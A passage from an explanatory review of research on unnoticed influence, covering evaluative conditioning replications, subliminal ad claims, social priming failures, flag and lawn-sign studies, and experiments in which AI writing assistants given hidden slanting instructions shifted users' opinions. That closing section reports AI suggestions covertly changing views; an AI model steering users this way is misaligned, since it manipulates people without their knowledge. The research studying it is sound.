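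The disagreement matters in practice because, if links form automatically, a slant spread across thousands of AI-written sentences could affect readers who never notice it. If people instead have to infer the relation, they need to notice that the politician keeps appearing with scandals, and they can then also ask whether the association is fair.

Convincing evidence of evaluative conditioning without awareness of the pairing would seriously challenge propositional theories. Failing to find it does less damage to dual-process theories, because their supporters can reply that the experiment created the wrong conditions for automatic learning. Much of the argument has therefore centred on one experiment whose designers thought they had created the right conditions.

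### Eleven minutes of Pokémon

Olson and Fazio told 45 female students that they were taking part in a study of video surveillance. Each student saw a new screen every second and a half and had to press a key as quickly as possible whenever a particular Pokémon, a Japanese cartoon character, appeared. Most screens were blank or showed something irrelevant to the task, such as an umbrella, a glass of milk, the word "concrete" or another Pokémon. The task had five blocks of 86 screens, each with a new target, and took nearly eleven minutes.

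Two Pokémon that were never targets, Shellder and Metapod, each appeared 20 times alongside a word or picture. One always appeared with something pleasant, such as the word "awesome" or a picture of puppies or a hot fudge sundae. The other appeared with words such as "awful" or with pictures of a cockroach or a man holding a knife. Olson and Fazio kept changing the accompanying item so that a student couldn't just remember that Metapod went with the puppies. The blank screens made the rhythm irregular and the pattern harder to spot. The student still had to look at everything, because the next item might be her target.

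Olson and Fazio then told the students that their feelings about some of the images might have slowed their responses, and asked them to rate several images from −4 to +4. The Pokémon paired with pleasant items scored 0.64 points higher on average. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.05, so the effect size was about 0.31.

To test awareness, Olson and Fazio showed each Pokémon with nine different items and asked how confident students were that the two had appeared together. Students were no more confident about the kind of item that had appeared with the Pokémon than about the opposite kind. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average difference was −0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.25. The group as a whole therefore did not remember the pairings well, though it may have remembered them slightly.

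In a second experiment with 56 women, Olson and Fazio added the *Implicit Association Test*, which infers attitudes from reaction times. People sort pictures and words using two keys, and those who like Metapod should be faster when it shares a key with pleasant words than when it shares one with unpleasant words. The results showed the expected preference. The direct ratings did too, but the effect was significant only in a one-sided statistical test, which is easier to pass. The usual two-sided test would have given p = 0.06. Olson and Fazio excluded six women who mentioned at least one of the pairings when questioned, and concluded that their results "strongly suggest" that attitudes can form without awareness of the pairings.

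### Twelve laboratories repeat the experiment

By 2020, other researchers had cited this work more than 700 times, and some had used the task to try to change attitudes to alcohol or racial groups. But in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) found only 23 published studies of the supposedly unaware effect. The average effect was g = 0.20. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that null results went unpublished. After correction for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The typical study had a 14% chance of detecting an effect of the size Moran and colleagues later found, yet 48% of the published studies reported significant results.

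Moran and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered replication with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. Olson and Fazio supplied materials and approved the procedure, and Olson's laboratory took part. Each team chose two Pokémon that local students found unfamiliar and neutral. After the surveillance task, participants filled in two unrelated questionnaires, then repeatedly chose which of two images they preferred. Finally, they answered questions about what they had noticed.

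The replication team had set four rules in advance for deciding who had noticed the pairings. Kurdi and colleagues, including several members of that team, later added a stricter rule that excluded anyone who counted as aware under any of the four.

| Who counted as aware, and so dropped out of the analysis | People left | Effect among them (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who correctly described both pairings in their own words | 1,340 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
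| People who mentioned any systematic pairing in their own words | 1,007 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| People who said yes when asked directly whether such pairings had occurred | 755 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| People who said yes and also identified both Pokémon correctly with some confidence | 1,060 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| Anyone who counted as aware under any of these rules | 665 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.10 |

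The effect was significant only under the first rule, which Olson and Fazio had recommended, and it was small (g = 0.12). If preference scores follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 would lean towards the Pokémon paired with pleasant things. The first rule was also more lenient than the one in Olson and Fazio's second experiment of 2001, which had excluded anyone who mentioned even one pairing.

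### Did the effect replicate?

Moran and colleagues printed a response from Olson and Fazio, who called the result an "unqualified replication". Olson and Fazio pointed out that the effect went in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories under their own rule, and in 10, 9 and 11 under the other three. The four estimates did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.43), so the results did not establish that the choice of rule mattered. Moran and colleagues agreed that this made their result hard to interpret. FORRT's *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

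Eleven laboratories out of 12 is hard to explain by chance, since 12 coin tosses give at least 11 heads only about 3 times in 1,000. The count was 9 under the rule that excluded the most people, and chance could explain that much more easily, since 12 tosses give at least 9 heads about 7% of the time. We also can't tell from the count of 11 whether the people behind the effect were unaware of the pairing.

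Kurdi and colleagues argue that many of them were not. They divided participants into three groups by their written answers. The 110 fully aware people had described both pairings, and they showed an effect of 0.31. Another 333 were partly aware, for example because they had described only one pairing or had mentioned a pattern without saying which items were pleasant. They showed an effect of 0.36. The remaining 1,007 mentioned no pattern and showed an effect of 0.05, not significantly different from zero.

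Olson and Fazio's rule put the partly aware people in the same group as the unaware people. Weighting the two effects by the number of people in each gives

(1,007 × 0.05 + 333 × 0.36) / 1,340 = 0.13

which is almost exactly the 0.12 in the table. A quarter of the supposedly unaware group therefore accounts for most of its effect. This also explains why the four rules did not differ significantly. The comparison was between groups that largely consisted of the same people, so it could hardly have detected a difference. When Kurdi and colleagues compared the three separate groups, the difference was clear (p = 0.002).

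This explanation fits less well for some people in the partly aware group, who had noticed both pairings but mixed up which Pokémon went with which. If they had reasoned from what they remembered, they should have preferred the wrong one. Kurdi and colleagues do not report how many people made this mistake.

Olson and Fazio also object that strict rules can exclude people who only guessed the pattern. If the pairings have made someone like Metapod, she may guess that it appeared with pleasant things and be excluded as aware, even though the experiment was looking for people whose preferences changed without their noticing the pairings. This could have lowered the last three estimates in the table. It is less likely to have affected the second, which was also only 0.05, because people had to bring up the pattern themselves. Unreliable awareness tests have the opposite effect because they leave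 aware people in the unaware group, as Shanks showed with regression to the mean.

The scoring of awareness may also be unreliable. Under the second rule, the share of participants who counted as aware ranged from 15% to 74% across laboratories, although all the laboratories used the same instructions. Kurdi and colleagues could not explain this variation by cultural differences, and suspect that the people scoring the written answers interpreted them differently.

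The strictest analysis makes a sizeable effect without awareness unlikely, but it cannot exclude a very small one. Kurdi and colleagues compared the hypothesis of no effect with two alternatives. The data favoured no effect by a factor of 23 over an alternative that allowed for a wide range of effects, including large ones. Against an alternative concentrated on effects below 0.2, as the earlier literature would suggest, the factor was only 1.6, which is close to no evidence either way. The surveillance task therefore provides no good evidence that unnoticed pairings work, but it does not rule out an effect of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also did not test whether thousands of pairings over a year would have a larger effect than 20 pairings in eleven minutes.

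### When a wrong answer comes from a phobia

Other researchers have tested awareness separately for each item. They show people many neutral pictures, each paired with something pleasant or unpleasant, then ask which kind of thing each picture appeared with. If someone answers wrongly, they count that person as unaware of the pairing. In such studies, the effect often vanishes for pictures whose pairings people got wrong, and sometimes reverses, so that people prefer pictures that appeared with something unpleasant.

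Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, suspected that the method was making unaware effects look smaller. A person with a phobia of dogs might see a stranger's photo next to a puppy, come to dislike the stranger, and correctly remember that something unpleasant was there. The researcher has classified puppies as pleasant, so the answer counts as wrong, and a fully conscious effect appears in the data as an unconscious effect in the wrong direction. In computer simulations, a few such cases were enough to hide even a medium or strong unaware effect.

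The solution was to ask each participant which pictures they found pleasant and to score their answers accordingly. Ingendahl and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with a total of 502 people. In the first three, the correction removed the reversal but revealed no effect in the expected direction. This result is useful evidence because they had set out to fix a bias against detecting unaware conditioning and still found no such conditioning.

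The fourth experiment showed how much guessing can distort the results. A hundred people saw each of 48 pairings only once, and their memory answers were correct for 53% of them, compared with 50% for pure guessing. Overall, pairing had a small effect on liking. Among correctly answered pairings, the effect was about five times as large as the overall effect, and among the others it was nearly four times as large in the opposite direction. People with almost no memory of the pairings had evidently answered based on what they liked, so sorting the pairings by whether the answer was correct amounted to sorting them by whether liking matched the pairing. Ingendahl and colleagues advise against using this kind of test to measure unaware conditioning, but they concede that their own results do not completely rule out such conditioning.

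Some studies have found that pairings can change liking even when people do not remember them. Schmidt and De Houwer (2012) paired invented words such as "nijaron" with pleasant or unpleasant real words, and report that liking for the invented words changed although contingency awareness was "completely lacking". Ingendahl and colleagues mention two studies from 2020, one by Waroquier's team and one by Jurchiș's, in which pairings seemed to influence people who said they were guessing at random when asked about the pairings. Stahl and colleagues did not replicate this in 2023, using a test in which people press one pair of buttons if they remember a pairing and another pair if they do not.

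### Preventing people from noticing

Researchers can also prevent people from noticing the pairing, which avoids having to sort them afterwards by whether they noticed. Kurdi and colleagues summarise three experiments that did this. Stahl and colleagues (2016) showed items too briefly for people to see them consciously, Högden and colleagues (2018) hid them with continuous flash suppression, and Dedonder and colleagues (2014) placed them just outside the centre of the person's gaze. None of these experiments produced convincing evidence that pairings worked without awareness.

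Earlier experiments with subliminal items had been somewhat more encouraging. In 1992, Krosnick and colleagues flashed pleasant or unpleasant images just before photographs of a woman doing everyday things, and the images affected how much people liked her. But a later test showed that people could tell when an image had appeared, even if they could not say what it was. With shorter flashes, the effect was only marginal. Olson and Fazio also note that a pleasant image may briefly make people more positive about whatever comes next, without changing their attitude to the woman. They give more weight to five experiments by De Houwer and colleagues. When the results were combined in 1997, they showed a significant effect, but it was small and inconsistent.

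As with the hidden outlines, experiments that hide an item provide little evidence about pairings in plain view. Experiments that overload people's attention are closer to everyday life, because people can see both items but a demanding second task makes it hard to notice that they are paired. According to Kurdi and colleagues, pairings had no detectable effect under these conditions either. Someone hurrying to finish an email while suggestions appear is in a similar position, so this evidence implies that pairings within the suggestions would have little effect on them.

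The misattribution theorists can still argue that none of these experiments made it easy enough to confuse the source of a feeling. In their response to the replication, Olson and Fazio say that the size of the effect depends on how easily people can make this mistake, and that future studies should concentrate on that. On their theory, confusion should be most likely when the emotional item is mild and appears at the same time as the neutral one. The replication showed the paired items at the same time, about a centimetre apart. Ingendahl and colleagues also showed the items at the same time, used mild pictures, and likewise found no effect. The theory could still be right under other conditions, but its supporters would need to specify them in advance.

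### Can people resist a pairing they notice?

The evidence that pairings change what people like is much stronger when people notice the pairing. But noticing it protects them only if they can disregard it. A shopper may know that the puppies in an insurance advert have nothing to do with the quality of the insurance and still feel a little warmer towards the company.

Hütter and Sweldens (2018), in *Dissociating controllable and uncontrollable effects of affective stimuli on attitudes and consumption*, tested this in six experiments. They told some participants to let the images influence them, liking brands shown with pleasant pictures and disliking brands shown with unpleasant ones. They told others to do the reverse, on the grounds that a bad product can have attractive advertising. People in the reversal group did come to prefer the brands shown with unpleasant pictures, but their preference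 was weaker than the other group's preference for brands shown with pleasant ones, so the pictures still seemed to have some of their usual effect.

To measure that pull, Hütter and Sweldens used a simple model of how people decide whether to call a product good or bad. With probability c, a person succeeds in following the instruction. If that fails, then with probability u the picture determines the answer regardless of the instruction. If neither happens, the person guesses. Now compare how often people say "good" about products with pleasant pictures and about products with unpleasant pictures. Guessing affects both equally and cancels out, so the gap in the direction people were aiming for is

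when told to follow the pictures: c + (1 − c) × u
when told to reverse them: c − (1 − c) × u

With c = 0.36 and u = 0.30, the gap is 55 percentage points for the people following the pictures and 17 for the people reversing them. If people could fully control the influence, u would be zero and the two gaps would be equal.

Hütter and Sweldens found that u, the influence people could not control, was above zero. Paying people for doing well and distracting them during the task affected c, the influence they could control, as one would expect, but had no detectable effect on u. Both u and c predicted which products people chose and consumed. So people could largely resist a picture's influence when they tried, but apparently not completely.

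The remaining influence does not establish the automatic link that dual-process theorists had been looking for. In *Evidence Suggestive of Uncontrollable Attitude Acquisition replicates in an Instructions-based Evaluative Conditioning*, Corneille, Mierop and colleagues, including Hütter, repeated the procedure with 188 people but left out the pairings. Participants saw 24 unfamiliar products and read in headings that 12 would later appear with pleasant pictures and 12 with unpleasant ones. They then rated the products without ever seeing the pictures. The values of c and u in the calculation above come from this experiment, so they cannot reflect a link built up from repeatedly seeing two things together.

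Corneille and colleagues suggest that people must first form the ordinary impression before they can reverse it. They then have two opposing thoughts about the product, and sometimes the original one comes to mind first. If so, the leftover influence would itself come from understanding a sentence. They also warn that labeling u "uncontrollable" does not show that it is, and none of them believes that full control of these effects is impossible.

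Forgetting can produce similar results. A person may see a product with a pleasant picture, correctly decide that the picture is misleading, and later remember the pleasantness but not the decision. Their rating then looks as if they never controlled the picture's influence. *How People (Fail to) Control the Influence of Affective Stimuli on Attitudes* (2024) reports that when people learn an association is misleading while they are looking at it, they can build this into the impression they store. If they find out later, they are more likely to store the correction separately, and can then forget it. But forgetting did not fully explain the results, and the study found further evidence that people fail to control some of the influence as they take in the pairing.

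This suggests that if an AI assistant has a known slant, a warning next to the slanted sentence would work better than a correction a week later. But participants in these experiments had no earlier opinion of the products, knew which influence to resist and had clear instructions to resist it. People using a writing assistant normally have no such instructions.

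## Can hidden messages and background cues change what people choose?

Someone can come to like a product slightly more and still never buy it. Most of the experiments on repetition and pairing measured ratings, but advertisers and political campaigns want purchases and votes. Researchers who study choices and behaviour mostly use *priming*, which means showing people a cue to try to influence a later judgement or action. The cue may be subliminal, such as a briefly flashed brand name, or in plain view, such as a flag in the corner of a questionnaire.

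### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

On 12 September 1957, market researcher James Vicary held a press conference about a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he claimed that for six weeks that summer he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*, too fast for the audience to read. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports that popcorn sales had supposedly risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

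The president of the Psychological Corporation, a company that produced psychological tests, challenged Vicary to repeat his experiment. Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?* reports that he could not reproduce the gains and admitted making up the results. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) describes a 1962 interview with the magazine Advertising Age in which Vicary said he had collected too little data to be meaningful. Accounts of the hoax still disagree on how long the flashes supposedly lasted, with some giving three milliseconds and others a third of a millisecond.

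The story still influenced legislation in several states. A fabricated result can't show whether hidden messages work, but psychologists eventually tested the idea properly.

### Thirsty people and iced tea

The best-known positive result comes from Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*. In their first experiment, people did a visual detection task on a computer while the words "Lipton Ice" flashed up 25 times, too briefly to see. For a control group, the meaningless letters "Npeic Tol" flashed up instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a common mineral water, without receiving either. The hidden brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice and to say they intended to drink it, but only if they were thirsty. A second experiment had the same result.

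At most, the flashes brought one brand to mind for thirsty people who were about to choose a drink anyway. They did not make people who weren't thirsty want a drink.

In 2011 Thijs Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues studied the role of habit. Summaries by The American Genius and in Changing Minds' *Subliminal messages* both report that thirsty people tended to pick the flashed brand even if they usually preferred its rival. Flashing a brand that was already their firm favourite made no difference, presumably because they would have chosen it anyway.

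A warning seems to remove the effect. The Psychologist describes an experiment with 173 students in which Verwijmeren's team flashed the name of a drink, 7-Up or Nestea, for 17 milliseconds. A control group was shown no brand name. The team told half of the others beforehand that they would be exposed to a subliminal message and that such messages can affect behaviour. Thirsty students who were warned did not shift towards the flashed brand. *Warning* (2013), the paper itself, also reports that warnings weakened the effect. It is odd that a warning could protect people from a word they cannot see. The warned students may have chosen their usual favourite as a precaution, or some of the unwarned students may have glimpsed the name, so that the original effect was not entirely subliminal.

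Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, tried more realistic conditions. In their first study, flashing the name of a less popular brand made thirsty people more inclined to buy it, even when it was up against the market leader. In the second, the flashes also affected which brand thirsty people chose in a simulated shop. In the third, which added a 15-minute wait before the choice, the effect disappeared. The results with and without the wait may not differ significantly, so the wait may not be the reason. A brief effect could be enough for an app, which can show a cue a second before the "buy" button, whereas a cinema advertiser would need the effect to last until people reached a shop.

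Some evidence suggests that hidden material can influence people for longer than 15 minutes. PsyPost (2017) reports on two experiments that flashed pairs of items, such as a face with an occupation or a foreign word with its translation. When people later judged whether the person had a high or low income, or whether a translation was correct, the hidden pairs affected their answers 15 to 25 minutes afterwards. These were guesses about facts, and people had little else to base them on, whereas someone choosing a drink already knows which one they like. Lowery (2007), who studied whether such effects could last, observed that most experiments measure them within a few minutes.

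The thirst effect may not be reliable. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* reports an attempt to reproduce it. A first experiment with 230 people found some signs of an effect. A second, with 146 people whom the researchers had made as thirsty as possible, found none. If those 146 were split evenly between two groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift in choices of about 22 percentage points, such as from 50% to 72%. It is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but very weak evidence against a small one.

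### Hidden smiles and changes of mood

Thirst also mattered in an experiment where people saw subliminal smiles or frowns and then had the chance to drink. *Unconscious affective reactions to masked happy versus angry faces influence consumption behavior* reports that smiles made thirsty people pour and drink more, and made them willing to pay more for the drink. Frowns had the opposite effect. People did not report feeling any better or worse, so the effect did not seem to work through a mood they could notice.

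Other researchers have tried to change people's mood directly. In 2006 Chartrand, van Baaren and Bargh flashed 75 pleasant or unpleasant words at people. Those shown pleasant words reported a better mood afterwards than those shown unpleasant ones. But the researchers checked for awareness only by questioning people at the end, which is an unreliable test.

Pillaud and Ric compared hidden and visible material. People judged whether shapes were squares or diamonds, and a word or picture appeared for 33 milliseconds before each shape. Each participant got 110 of these items, either all pleasant or all unpleasant. Half of the participants could see the items, and their mood moved in the expected direction. A mask hid the items from the other half, and their mood moved the opposite way, so hidden pleasant words made people feel slightly worse. Pillaud and Ric's *The Impact of Minimal Exposure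 to Affective Information on Mood* combined 22 studies with 2,159 people and found the same pattern, although emotional faces had no detectable effect on mood.

They propose that the reversal happens because people try to keep their emotions balanced. Someone who sees a pleasant word knows where the pleasantness comes from, but someone who doesn't see it may take it for their own state and shift their attention towards less pleasant things. Other teams still need to confirm the reversal, because only five of the combined studies hid words or pictures rather than faces. Pillaud or Ric worked on four of those, and the fifth was the 2006 experiment, which found the opposite. The result for visible material applies to a more ordinary situation, because people's mood changed even though they were ignoring words in plain view. But the studies measured mood straight after the task, which doesn't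 show whether preferences changed.

### Reading about old age and walking slowly

In a 1996 experiment by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows, students rearranged scrambled words into sentences. One group's words included several related to old age, and those students reportedly walked more slowly when they left. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) explains that earlier research had suggested unnoticed cues could shift immediate feelings and judgements, whereas this experiment seemed to show that activating an idea could have a lasting influence on what people do. The students could read every word, so they lacked only influence awareness.

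The theory is that reading about old age activates everything a person associates with it, including slowness, and that this makes them move more slowly. If this were true, background text could change behaviour in many ways. For example, hotel reviews full of words about luxury might make people spend more at dinner.

In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues published a repeat of the walking experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and the students did not slow down. In a second experiment, the team led half of the experimenters to expect slower walking and half to expect faster walking. The words about old age slowed people only when the experimenter expected slower walking. Experimenters may have revealed their expectations through their speech or behaviour. If so, participants were influenced without recognising it, but the influence came from a person in the room.

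That year the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called himself a "general believer" in this research, wrote to Bargh and others in the field to warn of an approaching "train wreck". His reasons, according to Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, included failed replications, unpublished negative results and a fraud case in the Netherlands.

In another experiment, people who had marked two points far apart on graph paper said they felt less close to their families. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, could not reproduce this effect or a related one on judgements about food. In a classic 1979 experiment, people who had read hostile sentences judged a stranger called Donald to be more hostile. *Registered Replication Report* (2018) found a difference in the predicted direction on one of its two measures, but concluded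 that the method doesn't produce an effect researchers can routinely detect.

### Seventy attempts to repeat the findings

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected every close replication they could find of studies on *social priming*, the claim that subtle cues change people's judgements, attitudes or behaviour. A close replication follows the original procedure as exactly as possible. They found 70, covering 49 findings. The original studies averaged 63 participants and a large effect (d = 0.72). The replications averaged 434 participants.

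| Who ran the replication | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team with at least one of the original authors | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

If none of the effects were real, each test would still have a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, so 52 tests should produce one or two. The chance of getting none is 0.975⁵², or about 27%. The independent results therefore look like what we would expect if every effect were zero. If every true effect were 0.2 and each study had about 130 participants, roughly ten of the 52 tests should have been significant in that direction.

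Some defenders of the original work suggest that the independent teams lacked skill. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that those teams included more than 160 researchers. Others argue that priming depends on subtle features of the setting, so a failed replication shows only that some feature was different. This could explain a few failures, but to explain all 52, some feature would have had to cancel the effect every time, and nobody has specified in advance what it is.

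The original authors may also have had more freedom in how they analysed their data, or may have wanted a positive result more. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. This fits these explanations but does not settle the matter, because the preregistered replications may mostly be the independent ones.

A better objection is that the independent teams tested only 35 findings, which are not a random sample of the field, and may have chosen ones they already doubted. In 2023 Dai and colleagues combined the wider literature, corrected for publication bias in several ways and concluded that priming does affect behaviour. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that no correction works well if the published studies are biased enough, and that nobody knows how biased these are. They accept that their count doesn't disprove every claim about social priming,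 but they think its supporters now need to show that independent teams can reproduce the effects. Apart from two unpublished ones, the replications date from 2019 or earlier, so the count doesn't include any later successes.

### Priming that does replicate

By contrast, many laboratories have reproduced *semantic priming*, in which one word makes a related word easier to process. People recognise "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse" than after seeing "cat". They also identify a briefly flashed word more accurately if a related word came first.

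One reason is that researchers can measure them many times in the same person. Suppose a related word saves 20 milliseconds, and a person's reaction times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds. The uncertainty in the average difference between the two kinds of trial is

150 × √(2 / number of trials of each kind).

With 100 trials of each kind, the uncertainty is 21 milliseconds for one person. Averaging over 30 people reduces it to about 4 milliseconds, so an effect of 20 milliseconds is easy to detect. If the same 30 people were split into two groups of 15 and each responded only once, the uncertainty would be 55 milliseconds, even if we ignore differences between people. The walking experiments were more like this second design, because each student walked out only once.

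The claim about semantic priming is also much smaller. A suggested sentence about the cost of rent caps may bring "taxes" to a writer's mind a little sooner. That could affect the next word they type, but it isn't evidence that they will think worse of rent caps.

### A flag in the corner of the screen

The flag experiments come closest to the fear of background influence on politics, because they used an everyday symbol and asked people how they had voted in a real election. In 2011 Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin published *A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism*. Shortly before the 2008 US presidential election, 183 people answered an online survey about how they intended to vote. Some were shown a version with a small American flag in the top left corner. The researchers reported that this group was more inclined to vote for the Republican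 candidate, John McCain, and more likely to say after the election that they had voted for him. Eight months later, the same group was less satisfied with President Obama. Both Republicans and Democrats shifted, although about 90% of participants had said that seeing a flag would not affect their vote.

In the second experiment, 70 people guessed the time of day in photographs of various places. Those whose photographs included American flags then expressed more conservative beliefs.

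*Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined* (Carter, Pandey and colleagues, 2020) explains the effect eight months after one glimpse of a flag as a chain of events, not as the flag staying active in people's minds. The flag affected what people said they intended to do, and people tend to act consistently with their stated intentions. Someone who had voted for McCain would naturally be less happy with Obama the following summer. Carter made a similar point in National Geographic's *Seeing an American flag can shift voters towards Republicanism*, which discussed why one more flag should matter to Americans, who see so many. He thought it mattered because people saw it when they declared how they would vote. On this account, even an influence that lasts a few seconds can have lasting consequences if it comes just as someone commits to a decision.

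The flag effect did not replicate in the Many Labs project, in which laboratories ran the same set of well-known experiments. The project used the version with photographs and had 4,896 participants. With that many people in two equal groups, the margin of error is about 0.06 standard deviations, so even an effect of 0.1 should have been detectable. BioEdge's *#Repligate* lists the flag study among those that failed to replicate.

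The original team responded in *Commentary On The Attempt To Replicate The Effect Of The American Flag* (Ferguson, Carter and Hassin, 2014) and later went through their own files, where they found 33 unpublished flag experiments from 2006 to 2016. They left out two because the groups differed in their politics before anyone saw a flag, and added the two published ones, for a total of 33 studies with 9,656 people. The flag moved people to the right in the earlier studies, even without the published results, but its effect was close to zero in the later ones.

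Carter and colleagues had predicted such a decline. They argue that many Americans associated the flag with the Republican Party after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this association weakened during Obama's presidency, so the flag's effect should have changed too. But they accept that the early results may have been false positives.

The sizes of their studies are a reason to take that possibility seriously. The 13 studies up to 2010 averaged 113 people (1,468 in total), while the 20 from 2012 onwards averaged 409 (8,188 in total). Even without bias, the margin of error is about 0.10 standard deviations for the early average effect and 0.04 for the later one. Researchers are also more likely to continue with an idea if their first experiments work, so the early results of a long project tend to be luckier than the later ones. Publishing everything afterwards does not remove that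 bias. The team also moved from paper questionnaires to online surveys over the same years, so it is hard to separate the passage of time from the change of method.

Discover's *The American flag further polarizes Democrats and Republicans* describes another experiment, in which the flag pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart in a representative sample of 752 people in the US. That might be because being American means different things to each group. But if a flag can move everyone to the right in one study, nobody in another and the two parties in opposite directions in a third, the theory can explain almost any result. To test it, researchers would need to measure what the flag means to people first and then predict which way each group will move.

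### Signs beside the road

In *The effects of lawn signs on vote outcomes*, Green, Krasno and colleagues (2015) worked with four American campaigns to test whether a background cue changes the result of an election, which laboratory and online experiments can't show. They randomly chose which voting precincts would get signs and compared the official results. Voters might also see signs while driving through a neighbouring precinct, so the researchers treated precincts next to those with signs as a separate group and used only the remaining ones as controls. They also adjusted for past election results.

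| Election | What the sign showed | Precincts with signs, next to signs, and neither | Change in vote share where there were signs, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, New York State | The candidate's name | 23, 49, 16 | +2.5 (1.7) |
| Mayoral primary, Albany | The candidate's name and party, on supporters' own lawns | 15, 41, 13 | −1.4 (5.7) |
| Governor, Virginia | An attack on the opponent, designed like a "For Sale" sign | 30, 76, 25 | +1.8 (0.9) |
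| County primary, Pennsylvania | Two names and "The Conservative Team" | 20, 44, 24 | −1.2 (2.6) |
| All four combined | | | +1.7 (0.7) |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from about 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Neighbouring precincts also moved by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.6. The signs had no detectable effect on turnout, so Green and colleagues think the signs changed how people voted rather than whether they voted. They calculate that even someone who was fairly sure at first that signs do almost nothing should now put the chance of a positive effect at about 97%.

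That confidence depends heavily on one election. To combine the results, the researchers gave each one a weight of

1 / (standard error)².

Virginia therefore gets a weight of 1 / 0.9² = 1.23, about 70% of the total, while New York gets 0.35, Pennsylvania 0.15 and Albany 0.03. Without Virginia, the other three average 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is compatible with no effect. The researchers acknowledge that they had not planned to pool the four studies. A small effect is still the best estimate, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

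Nobody knows why the signs would work. One idea is the mere exposure effect, but in earlier experiments, a familiar name's advantage seemed to fade when voters learned other things about the candidates, such as their jobs. Familiarity is also an unlikely explanation in Virginia, where both candidates for governor were well known and the sign named only the one it attacked. Signs that mentioned a party or ideology did no better than others, and neither did signs on supporters' lawns, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that either feature helps. Green and colleagues leave open the idea that signs make a campaign look serious. If voters see a candidate's signs everywhere and conclude that the candidate has a real chance of winning, they are making a sensible inference from something they have seen.

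Signs that openly ask people to vote have had mixed results. *Do Billboard Advertisements Increase Voter Turnout?* (Green, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in four states in which billboards raised turnout by 2.3 percentage points from 18.4%. It also describes a yard-sign campaign that had no effect.

None of this is evidence of subliminal influence. The New York campaign clustered signs at the largest intersections and on the busiest roads so that as many voters as possible would see them, and the one in Virginia was a joke that worked only if people read it. The researchers counted votes by precinct and did not interview voters, so they could not distinguish any voters who studied the signs and deliberately changed their minds from any who drove past every day and never thought about them again.

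## Do AI writing suggestions and similar features change views without users realising?

The lawn-sign researchers knew how each precinct had voted, but not what the voters had noticed. Experiments on AI writing assistants can measure both people's opinions and whether they noticed the influence. The experimenter randomly chooses who writes with a slanted assistant, asks everyone for their opinion afterwards, and then asks those who used the assistant whether they noticed the slant and whether they think it affected them.

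### Is social media good for society?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant using GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. When they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey text, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

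In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had an effect of d = 0.19 in the other direction. The effect on what people wrote was much larger, at about d = 0.5.

Some of that difference in the writing was due to convenience, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant most closely. But even those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences produced posts that leaned towards its side (d = 0.34). On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5% from the assistant without changes.

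The experiment covered a single topic, which the team had chosen partly because few people have entrenched views on it.

### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including four of the five researchers from the 2023 study, followed it with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

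| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model behind the assistant | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Essay topic | Standardised testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Slant | In favour of testing | Conservative or liberal, depending on the topic |
| Comparisons | People who wrote unaided, and people who read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing | People who wrote unaided, and each person's own opinion some weeks earlier |

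In the first experiment, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. If half of them had moved one step, for example from neutral to mildly in favour, the difference would be about the same. Dolan does not express the shift in standard deviations, but if the standard deviation were 1.2 points, Cohen's d would be about 0.4.

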